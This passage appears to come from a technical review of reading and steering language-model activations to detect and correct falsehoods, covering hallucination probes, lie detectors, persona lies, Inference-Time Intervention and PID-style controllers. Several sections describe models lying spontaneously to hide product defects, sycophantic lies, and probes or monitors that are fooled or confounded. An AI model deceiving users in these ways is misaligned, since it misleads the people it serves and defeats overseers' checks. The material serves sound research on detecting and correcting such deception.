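The earliest reading comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, fit a logistic probe at every layer to one attention head, a component of the attention module, chosen for its performance on the training data. If $L_l$ is the reading at layer $l$ and the model has $m$ layers, the detector's score is simply

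$$\bar L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} L_l,$$

with higher values pointing toward falsehood. Across six models and four benchmarks, this average had the highest AUC among the compared methods in 23 of 24 cases.

That headline result covers two different tasks. On three of the benchmarks, the probe judges a statement that is already in the prompt. Only TruthfulQA tests whether the probe can predict errors in an answer the model has not yet written. AUCs on TruthfulQA ranged from 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 on a benchmark of simple true and false statements. Most of the margins over the next-best method on TruthfulQA were also smaller than the variation between test folds.

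Guo and colleagues give a formula that shows what such an AUC would mean for a controller. Suppose the readings for true and false answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to $d \approx 0.95$. Even with the threshold placed halfway between the averages, about 32% of true answers and 32% of false ones would fall on the wrong side. At an AUC of 0.95 the figure is still 12%. A loop that corrected every answer with a "false" reading would thus interfere with many true ones.

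A probe that runs before the model answers may largely be detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong. It could plausibly be used to flag those questions, but it is doubtful as an error signal for steering, because an edit that improved the reading might only make the question look more familiar.

The experiments suggest that designers can reduce noise by averaging over layers. Averaging over all layers beat the best single layer on all 18 combinations of model and statement benchmark, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of AUC. Fitting a separate weight for each layer instead of averaging changed the result by at most 0.72 points. When Guo and colleagues cut the training data to one sixteenth, the fitted weights did worse than the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points.

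Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, read finished text instead. At each layer they train a nonlinear predictor $f$ and ask which directions in activation space its output is most sensitive to. For $n$ training activations $a_i$, they compute the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(a_i)\,\nabla f(a_i)^\top,$$

in which $\nabla f$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions along which $f$ changes most. They project the activation onto these directions at every layer and feed all the results to a final classifier.

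They tested this on seven detection tasks, covering hallucination, harmful requests, toxicity and untruthful answers. The largest gain came on the question-answering part of HaluEval. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, their detector was right 93.8% of the time, while asking the same model for a verdict gave 60.0% and asking GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, gave 65.2%. On FAVA, where the task is to notice at least one hallucination in a passage, the detector's 68.4% and GPT-4o's 66.9% were within each other's margins of error. On TruthGen, a set of truthful and untruthful responses, the best detector on Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.890, against 0.845 for asking the model. (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.)

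The advantage over asking the model therefore varies widely by task. HaluEval supplies ready-made right and wrong answers, and a detector trained on about 12,000 examples may have learned the style of the wrong ones. Reusing the directions to detect hallucinations in HaluEval's general set tested this possibility, and accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 76.8% from asking the model. The nonlinear predictors added little on the original task, since linear regression at every layer reached 92.9%.

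Both methods take their readings at a single token. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *HD-NDEs*, point out that the last token may reveal little about an error in the middle of an answer. They compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question that ended in the same words, and found the final activations nearly identical. Their detector follows the activation through the whole text. It compresses each token's activation to 1,024 numbers, joins these into a continuous path $Y$, and updates a summary $z$ along it:

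$$z(t) = z(0) + \int_0^t f(s, z(s))\, dY(s).$$

Each change in the activations alters $z$ by an amount that depends on the summary so far, and a neural network $f$ learns this dependence. A classifier then takes $z$ as input. One variant drops the path from the integral, and another adds random noise.

The gains were largest where true and false statements differed by only a few words. On statements about companies, a standard last-token probe on LLaMA-2-7B had an AUC of 0.54, and the version with noise had 0.74. On TruthfulQA, they scored 0.875 and 0.883. Li and colleagues had chosen TruthfulQA answer pairs that differed most in wording, which made the last token more informative. For the pairs that differed by only a few words, GPT-4o wrote the opposite statements, for example by changing "orbits" to "doesn't orbit". If most of the false statements contained an added negation, a detector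 that reads every token could have scored well by detecting the negation rather than the falsehood.

The equation runs forward in time, so a controller could in principle update $z$ after each token, but the experiments scored only complete statements. The method does not estimate its own uncertainty, and it takes about twice as long to train as the last-token probe.

### Transfer to new topics and to lies

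A controller will encounter subjects that its designer did not label, and the evidence on whether truth probes work on them looks contradictory. Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe for each of several datasets and found that they generally failed on new tasks. Most pairs of probes pointed in clearly different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5.

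Part of the disagreement concerns how to compare directions. An activation of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, but in the data of Ying and colleagues nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without ever disagreeing about an example. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

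$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. Near-orthogonal probes are therefore weaker evidence of separate representations than they appear. The transfer failures are still real, and a controller would have to handle them.

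Short, tidy statements are also an easy test. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used the models' own answers to trivia questions. Right and wrong answers tend to differ in length and phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences instead of correctness. To prevent this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to tell whether the appended word was correct, as it is when "True" follows a right answer or "False" follows a wrong one. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the answer alone nor the appended word alone predicts the label.

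Training used only TriviaQA questions, and testing used two other question sets without retraining. PopQA is the harder of those two because it asks about obscure people and things.

| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | balanced | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2B | conventional | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | balanced | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
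| Llama-3.2-3B | conventional | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | balanced | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | conventional | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

On Gemma and Llama, the conventional probe was better on familiar questions and worse on new ones, as one would expect if it relied on quirks of TriviaQA. However, the two probes also read different tokens, which may explain part of the difference. Even the higher AUCs are too low for a controller that acts on single answers.

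The appended word also requires a finished answer and some extra computation, so a controller could not just insert it into an answer that is still being generated. When Bhandari and colleagues left the word out, the balanced probe still worked on Gemma, but it was near chance on Llama and no better than chance on Qwen.

The probes in the table are small neural networks, which beat linear probes in five of the six transfer tests. But with Qwen on PopQA, a difference of means reached 0.672, compared with 0.573 for the network. Nonlinearity also added little for Beaglehole and colleagues on HaluEval, so it is unclear whether more complicated probes are better.

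Deliberate falsehoods are harder for probes to detect than falsehoods on a new topic. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary statements had AUCs of about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Training the model for chat seems to make this worse. Probes for ordinary truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined falsehoods told in character. They told three models to act as one of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to yes-or-no questions. A falsehood counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently answers as an ordinary assistant. One could object that an actor in a role isn't lying. For a truthfulness controller the definition is reasonable,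 since the user receives the same false content either way.

In the first test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the personas, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona's prompt. The second test removed that clue by placing both answers after the persona's prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, above "[11]". These are the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

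| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
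| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built themselves. Its perfect score in the third test is unsurprising, because its training data included cases in which obeying required a false statement. Its scores in the two persona tests are better evidence, because it was not trained on personas. Those scores were at least 0.900 on all three models.

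The other rows suggest that these probes partly measured whether the model was doing as it was told. In most training data, the true answer is also the obedient one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, which it calls "perfect aliasing" because a sensor cannot tell the two signals apart. The true answer always matches the prescribed answer in its compliant contexts and is always the opposite in its deceptive contexts. If a probe is fitted only to compliant contexts, the data cannot determine which answer it tracks, even if the activations contain both. Designers should therefore include examples in which the instructions call for a false answer, though this won't remove every confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect in the obedience test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 on the personas.

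All these transfer results are AUCs, which measure only ranking, so a setpoint fitted on trivia may be wrong for medicine even where the ranking transfers.

### The self-reading problem

Suppose that a probe reads along $w$ and the controller adds $\alpha v$ to the activation. The reading changes by

$$w^\top (h + \alpha v) - w^\top h = \alpha\, w^\top v.$$

If the controller steers along the probe's own direction, so that $v = w$, the reading rises by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$. In the toy example, $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 1.25, so adding $4w$ raises the reading from 1 to 6 and the probe's probability of truth from 73% to 99.8%. The reading rises by the same amount whether the answer becomes true, stays false or turns into gibberish, so a reading on target after such an edit shows only that the actuator worked.

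The problem arises easily because it is convenient to reuse the probe's direction for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues use the leading eigenvector at each layer both to detect a concept and to steer toward it, but they evaluated the steering by other means. For example, when they steered models to translate Python programs into JavaScript, they had GPT-4o rate the results. They also tested 15 of the top-rated programs by hand, and 14 ran and passed the tests.

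Moving the sensor to a later layer is only a partial solution. The residual stream carries the addition forward, so with $F$ for the combined output of the next layer's modules,

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \alpha v + F(h_k + \alpha v).$$

A probe along $w$ at layer $k+1$ still picks up $\alpha\, w^\top v$, plus the modules' response. Only the response could be evidence about the model's behaviour.

A direction that detects a property also does not necessarily produce it when used for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with English and Chinese. The characters alone distinguish the two languages, so it is surprising that adding a direction found by classification can make a model translate. Steering is less certain to work for truth. Ying and colleagues found a general direction that classified statements with accuracies from 0.85 for logic to 1.00 for insider trading, but steering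 along such a direction slightly backfired in their test on Llama-8B. A controller that used it for both measurement and steering would have recorded an improvement while the model got worse.

The natural remedy is to add a second sensor that the control rule never uses. Its direction $w_2$ should satisfy $w_2^\top v = 0$ at the edited layer, so that the edit doesn't change its reading there. If the reading then rises at later layers, the rise must come from how the model processed the edit. Suitable directions seem to exist. Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually orthogonal general truth directions, all with high accuracy, and a designer could steer along one of these and read another.

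Sensors at right angles to each other don't necessarily make independent errors. The probes in the persona study were trained on quite different data, yet nearly all ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths. Two such sensors would agree and both be wrong. The second sensor should therefore be trained on data in which truth isn't correlated with the first sensor's most likely confound. It also must not be used for tuning. If a designer tries 50 gains and keeps the one with the best reading on the second sensor, the search will favour settings that happen to fool that sensor.

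A stricter version runs the generated text through an unedited copy of the model and takes the second reading from that copy, much as Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy to compute rewards. The edit can then affect the reading only through the generated words. This roughly doubles the computation, and the reading arrives after the controller has committed to a token. The copy also shares the original model's misconceptions, so a myth that the model represents as true would still pass the check.

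A probe may not remain accurate under steering. The AUCs in the studies above come from unedited activations, and a strong edit can move the activations to a region where the probe had no training examples. One can check this by grading a sample of answers produced under steering and recomputing the probe's AUC and calibration on them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) scores each direction separately as a sensor and as an actuator. The sensor score measures how well the direction separates true from false among held-out TruthfulQA answers, and the actuator score measures how far it widens the model's margin between the true answer and the best false one. The paper compares actuators at equal side effects, measured on 200 neutral sentences, so that a direction doesn't score higher just because the edit is stronger.

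## What a controller can change

A controller can act on its reading by changing the prompt, the activations or the probabilities for the next token. Retraining the weights is another option, which *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats as the slowest kind of feedback. But only an edit made during the run can be adapted to the question the model is answering.

| Input | Access needed | What an edit affects |
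|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | the text interface | every layer at that token, and all later tokens |
| Attention-head outputs | activations inside a layer | the rest of that layer, all later layers, and later tokens |
| Residual stream | activations between layers | all later layers, and later tokens |
| Output probabilities | the probabilities, or a way to adjust them | the choice of the next token, and everything that follows from that choice |

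### Prompt tokens

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as a control input and the text that follows it as the initial state $x_0$. An output $y$ is reachable if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce it. Writing $R^k(x_0)$ for the set of reachable outputs, they call a model $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset if

$$\Pr\{\, y \notin R^k(x_0) \,\} \leq \epsilon.$$

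"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested whether optimised prompts placed before Wikipedia passages could make a chosen token the most likely next token for Llama-7B, Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B. With ten prompt tokens or fewer, this worked at least 97% of the time for the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens to which the model had originally given the highest probabilities. For some of the least likely tokens, four prompt tokens were enough.

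Prompts can strongly influence the next token, but the researchers had to specify the target first. The same search can also find prompts that produce a wrong continuation, so reachability is of little help to a controller that lacks the right answer. The search uses gradients, so finding such a prompt requires the model's weights, although anyone can then type it in.

A controller can also insert tokens in the middle of an answer. In the formal system of Bhargava and colleagues, the controller decides at each step whether to write a token itself or let the model write one. Prasad and colleagues used this kind of input when they inserted corrections into unfinished answers.

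### Attention heads and Inference-Time Intervention

An attention module consists of several heads that work side by side, each of which adds its own vector to the residual stream. Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method of Li and colleagues, edits the outputs of a few heads, and it became a starting point for later work on truthful steering. It has four steps:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to its true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and train one probe per head on the head's output at the last token.
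2. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on held-out pairs, and keep the best $K$.
3. For each of these heads, compute a truthful direction $\theta$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its outputs along that direction.
4. While the model answers, add $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each chosen head at every new token.

Many heads did no better than chance, while the best one, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly. If $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $Q_h$ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, the edited attention module turns the stream $x$ into

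$$x' = x + \sum_{h} Q_h\,(a_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\theta_h),$$

where $\theta_h$ is zero for heads outside the chosen set. Nothing in the added term depends on the current activation. The whole intervention therefore amounts to one constant vector per layer, $\alpha \sum_h \sigma_h Q_h \theta_h$, which one could store in the model's bias terms once and for all. The method measures a great deal while it is being set up and nothing afterwards, so it is open loop.

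Li and colleagues settled on 48 of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads and a strength of 15, which pushes each chosen head 15 standard deviations along its direction. They compared the method with alternatives that used the same 5% of TruthfulQA, about 41 questions:

| LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
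| Inference-Time Intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Example answers and intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than editing the heads. Both methods produced about the same number of true answers, but roughly one in nine steered answers was uninformative, and steering hardly changed the multiple-choice score. Steering helped more on Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. For these models, the researchers fitted the directions on half the questions and tested them on the other half. Alpaca's true-times-informative score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, and Vicuna's rose from 51.5% to 74.0%.

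The choice of direction mattered a lot. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, with the best strength for each direction, random directions scored 31.2%, the probes' own weights 34.8% and the difference of means 42.3%. So the directions the probes used to detect truth worked poorly for steering. The choice of which heads to edit also mattered, since editing all of them scored only 35.4%.

A controller can also switch off attention heads. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) traces lying to a small number of heads and reports that disabling them reduces deception. It also finds that chat models carry out part of the computation for a lie at "dummy tokens", the chat-format tokens that precede the answer. An edit that starts with the first word of the answer might come too late to affect that computation.

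### The residual stream

An edit to the residual stream changes the input of every later layer. If layer $k$ computes $h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(h_k)$, a small edit $\delta$ grows or shrinks according to

$$\delta_{k+1} \approx (I + J_k)\,\delta_k,$$

where $I$ passes the edit on unchanged and the matrix $J_k$ describes how the output of the layer's modules responds to a small change in their input. After several layers the edit has passed through a product of such matrices, so an early edit has more opportunity to change what the model computes, and its final effect is harder to predict. An edit after the last layer can only shift the scores of the possible next tokens.

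Edits also spread from token to token. Amo Alonso and Pavone stress that the state at one layer consists of the vectors for all the tokens so far, because attention at later tokens reads from the earlier ones. An edit at token 10 therefore still influences token 50, even if the controller stopped editing at token 11. To undo the edit's influence, the controller would have to recompute every token since the edit.

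The effects of steering at several layers add up. Suppose the reading is 3, the target is 5 and the modules don't respond to the steering. A fixed vector that adds 2 at each of three layers takes the reading to 5, 7 and then 9, so a fixed vector applied at every layer needs a much lower strength than one applied at a single layer. A controller that takes a new reading at each layer adds 2 at the first layer and nothing after that.

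A controller can multiply activations by a matrix as well as add a vector to them. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) summarises a theoretical result by Singh, Ravfogel and others on giving two groups of activations the same average. The edit that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, adds the difference of means to one group and leaves the other alone. If the groups should also vary in the same way, the edit has to multiply the activations by a matrix.

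A prompt almost certainly cannot reproduce a steered activation exactly. Prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that if one of these points is shifted by a difference-of-means vector, the probability that it lands on another is zero. They also tested an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations, using three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

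The result depends on exact equality, however, so even a shift too small to change a single word would count as unreachable. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate matches to future work. A prompt may well produce the same answer through different activations. For a controller, the result is mainly another reason to check its probe on steered activations.

### Output probabilities

The last place to intervene is the list of scores from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token. Adding $b$ to one token's score multiplies its odds by $e^b$:

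$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A token with a probability of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so raising its probability to 50% takes a logit bias of $b = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$. The bias doesn't change the current activations, and it affects the rest of the answer only if it changes which token the model picks.

Changing only the output is often enough when the possible answers are known in advance. Villuri and colleagues, for example, used a fitted cut-off between YES and NO. For an open question, the controller needs information about which of tens of thousands of tokens to favour, and some methods get it from inside the model. *DoLa*, a baseline in several later papers, changes only the output but still needs access to the activations, because it contrasts the predictions of later and earlier layers.

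A controller can also choose among finished answers by sampling many and keeping the one with the highest probe reading. But it cannot choose an answer that never appears among the samples, even if the probe would rank that answer first. Gekhman and colleagues found some cases like this.

### Controllability

A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs brings it to any chosen state in finite time. With full access to the residual stream, this is trivially true of the activation of a single token. The layers follow $z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$, so to reach $z^*$ the controller sets

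$$u_k = z^* - \phi_k(z_k),$$

and the activation arrives in one step. If the controller may only add multiples of one vector at each layer, the activation is no longer controllable. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers, so such a controller has 28 numbers to choose, and it cannot reach every point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. It can still put a single reading on target at every layer. In neither case does controllability tell the designer which activation goes with a true answer.

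*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) examines which sentences a prompt can make a model generate. It defines a meaning as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent, and a meaningful sentence as one that could be put together from text on the internet, whether or not it is true. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model generate it with probability close to 1 in finitely many steps.

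The paper models a chatbot conversation as a user and a model taking turns to write tokens, and asks whether the user can make the last $\ell$ tokens take any chosen values. The first theorem gives a necessary condition. For any latest $\ell - 2$ tokens and any given next token, some choice of the earlier tokens must make the model produce that next token. The second theorem gives a much stronger condition that is sufficient. With all other tokens fixed, the map from one particular earlier token to the next token is a bijection, so each possible next token results from exactly one choice of the earlier token.

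Taken literally, the second condition fails for real models, because swapping one word for a synonym often leaves the next word unchanged. Soatto and colleagues instead postulate that the map is effectively a bijection between meanings, a postulate they call "the most fragile element of our analysis". They do not think anyone can test it with current methods. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore depends on an untested assumption.

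Bhargava and colleagues object that the result is hard to use in practice because it leaves out meaningless sentences, and prompts that look like gibberish can have strong effects. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates reachable and controllable sets from samples and finds that current language and image models are "seldom controllable on simple tasks". This need not contradict the 97% that Bhargava and colleagues report, since producing one token in a given passage is much easier than reaching every target from every starting point.

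Soatto and colleagues also consider a model that grades its own complete sentences and learns from the grades. Human annotations give this loop a reference to follow. Without external ground truth, they argue, the process is only a form of regularisation and adds no meaningful information.

The same argument applies to steering. A probe measures activations, which the model computes from the prompt and its weights. The controller computes its correction from that measurement and from directions fitted to old labels. If the prompt, the weights and the old labels contain no information about the answer to a new question, no choice of gain will add any. Feedback can still make the answer more accurate by bringing out information that the model has but does not use.

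### Detecting errors without correcting them

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether a direction that detects wrong answers can also fix them. They asked seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at five points, from just before the first token of the answer to four tokens into it.

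The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers at the layer where the probe worked best. It was added at one layer and only at the last token before the answer, with strengths of one, two and three standard deviations in either direction.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe AUC | Confidence AUC | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
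| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0% |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0% |

Steering corrected no wrong answers at any strength. The probes were also worse detectors than the model's own confidence, computed from the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, on all but the two smallest models. The largest gap, for Pythia-6.9B, is 0.157 in the abstract but 0.101 in the results table. Using the probe's score four tokens into the answer (0.604) instead of its best score would give exactly 0.157, which may explain the discrepancy. However, the probe can be used before the model writes anything, and Roy and colleagues recommend it for flagging risky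 questions at that point.

Steering corrected nothing in this experiment, but that is weak evidence against steering in general. Inference-Time Intervention pushed 48 attention heads by 15 standard deviations at every token, while this experiment made one push of at most three. The units are not quite comparable, but this experiment's edit was probably much weaker. A further check at the final layer also corrected nothing, but no later layers could respond to an edit there.

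The direction was also unpromising. It came from comparing the model's activations, before it began to answer, on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, so it may well have tracked how familiar each question was.

A result of exactly zero corrections is also odd. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total, and trying the edit on each at six strengths makes more than 14,000 attempts. One would expect a few to succeed by luck, particularly in the additional runs where the models sampled their answers at random, but those runs also produced no corrections. Roy and colleagues do not report how many answers changed at all, so one cannot tell whether the edit changed answers without correcting any or barely affected the model.

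### Overriding an instruction to deceive

*Caught and Corrected*, Glover's summary of a longer paper from the company CapSen AI, reports much better results for deception. The experiments use 48 scenarios in which a model has a reason to hide something, such as a defect in a product it is selling or its own error. The model learns the fact during the conversation and then has to answer a direct question about it. It often lies without being told to. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded about 6,900 responses, and the direction is the average activation for deceptive answers minus the average for honest ones.

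Used as a sensor, this direction separated deceptive from honest answers to the same scenario with AUCs of 0.84, 0.97 and 0.92 on Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, and 0.92 on Llama-3.3-70B. For the steering test, Glover added an explicit order to keep the problem hidden, and at most 7% of responses were then honest. Steering away from deception raised the share to 77%, 89%, 99% and 88%, respectively. With a request in the prompt to answer honestly, the share was at most 11%.

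Steering worked only at a few layers and within a limited range of strengths. Depending on the model, the direction could detect deception at 17 to 60 different layers, but adding it restored honesty at only three to nine. On Gemma-3-4B, a strength of 1.2 worked best, and at 2.0 the model produced repetitive fragments about having to cover something up.

Glover also built separate vectors for concealment, falsehood and minimisation. On the two larger Gemma models, the falsehood vector steered best, so the highest scores there may not come from the direction used as the detector. This qualifies the claim that one direction can both detect and steer, though all the vectors raised honesty far above the starting level.

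It is also unclear how specific the effect is. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares its deception directions with six random ones to show how much change any push of that size would cause. Glover's summary reports no such comparison. The same model also graded the training data and the results.

The steered answers disclosed more but were not always accurate. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. Told to hide this, Gemma-3-4B praised the battery. When steered, it admitted a confirmed defect but added that the battery "degrades completely" and is "unfixable", neither of which the scenario supports. The grader scored this answer as 0% deceptive. The steering direction is almost the same as one built from concealment alone, so it makes sense that steering against it would produce disclosures, including false ones. One test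 would be to steer the model while it sells a battery with no defect and see whether it invents one.

### Releasing knowledge and supplying it

A natural explanation for the difference between these results is that steering can bring out knowledge a model already has but cannot supply a missing fact. In Glover's scenarios, the conversation already contained the defect or the error rate. In the experiment by Roy and colleagues, the model had to recall an answer from its weights, and for many of the questions it probably had nothing to recall.

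Other results also fit the first half of this explanation, most clearly one from models that write code. Lucchetti and Guha, whose work Loftus and colleagues describe, studied how models predict the type of a variable, such as whether it holds text or a number. They began with programs where the model predicted correctly, then made changes that should not matter, such as renaming variables, until it failed. Steering often restored the correct prediction, and a vector computed from Python programs also worked on TypeScript. We know the model could do the task because it had predicted correctly before the changes.

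Lying under pressure, which the MASK benchmark measures, is a similar case. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that steering with one honesty direction raised Llama-3.3-70B's MASK honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%.

Edits can fail even when the model has the relevant information. In the medical experiment by Basu and colleagues, a probe could detect the hazards, but even the best edit left most of the misses uncorrected. A probe may detect information that the rest of the model has no established way of using.

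The evidence for the second half, that steering cannot supply facts, is weaker. Inference-Time Intervention improved accuracy on TriviaQA from 89.6% to 91.1% and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 46.6% to 51.3%. But the researchers scored the model by whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The model did not have to produce the answer itself, so these gains are compatible with release. The explanation also does not predict the zero that Roy and colleagues found, although that result seems to support it. Gekhman and colleagues showed that models sometimes know answers they fail to give, so an effective edit should have corrected at least a few errors. The two experiments also differ in the size of the models, the number of edited tokens and the kind of error.

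The best argument for the second half is about information. A single vector applied to every question cannot contain all the answers. A vector made for one question could contain its answer, for instance if someone copied activations from a prompt that states it, but then the fact comes from the designer rather than the controller.

One could test the explanation by sorting the questions a model gets wrong into three groups before steering. The model answers the first group correctly under some other prompt or in some of many samples. It never produces the right answer to the second group, but a probe ranks that answer first. In the third group, no prompt, sample or probe shows any sign of the right answer. The same edit at the same strength should correct many answers in the first group, perhaps some in the second, and no more than chance in the third. An even simpler test, using Glover's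 scenarios, is to delete the error rate from the conversation and steer as before. If the explanation is right, the model can at best admit that it doesn't know the figure.

For the third group, the controller would do better to steer the model toward "I don't know" than toward an answer. To get an answer instead, it has to use the prompt to supply the fact that the model never learned, for example from a search engine or a database.

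## Proportional, integral and derivative correction

Once a designer has chosen what to edit, the controller needs a rule for how strong the edit should be. The standard rule in engineering is PID control, which adds three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error, the integral term on the sum of past errors, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing.

Correcting in proportion to the current error alone may not be enough to reach a target. Suppose a heater supplies 1 kilowatt per degree of error to a room that loses 0.1 kilowatts per degree of difference from the outside temperature, which is 0 degrees. Holding the room at 20 degrees takes 2 kilowatts, but at 20 degrees the error is zero and the heater is off. The room therefore settles at about 18.2 degrees, where the heating and the losses are both about 1.8 kilowatts. An integral term keeps raising the heating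 until the error is zero. A derivative term reduces the heating when the room is warming quickly, so that the temperature doesn't overshoot the target.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a PID controller for a model that operates a robot. The controller measures a new error at every time step and applies the same correction to all the selected neurons. The correction must stay between 0 and 20, because stronger interventions made the robot worse at its task. The cap is sensible, but the sum of past errors can keep growing while the correction is at its maximum, and may then take many steps to come down. Because the minimum is 0, the controller also can't reverse the direction of the correction.

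An integral term can also help when small pushes have no effect. *Closing the Loop* steers a music generator through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of features and keeps only the strongest few. A weak push on a feature can leave it below the cut-off, where it is discarded. An integral term accumulates the error from one generated token to the next, so the push eventually becomes strong enough to lift the feature above the cut-off.

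### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues apply the rule across layers, with layer number in the role of time. Their method, PID Steering, computes one correction per layer from two sets of texts, for example toxic and non-toxic ones:

1. Run both sets up to layer $k$, adding the corrections already computed for earlier layers to the toxic set.
2. Subtract the average toxic activation from the average non-toxic one. This difference of means, $r(k)$, is the error.
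3. Compute the correction $u(k)$ and store it.
4. Move on to the next layer.

The formula for the correction is

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i\,\bigl(r(0) + r(1) + \dots + r(k-1)\bigr) + K_d\,\bigl(r(k) - r(k-1)\bigr),$$

where $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ are the three gains. If the error were a single number that measured 4, 3 and 1 at successive layers, gains of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 would give a correction of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (4+3) + 0.2 \times (1-3) = 0.8$ at the third. The derivative term is negative here because the error is already falling fast.

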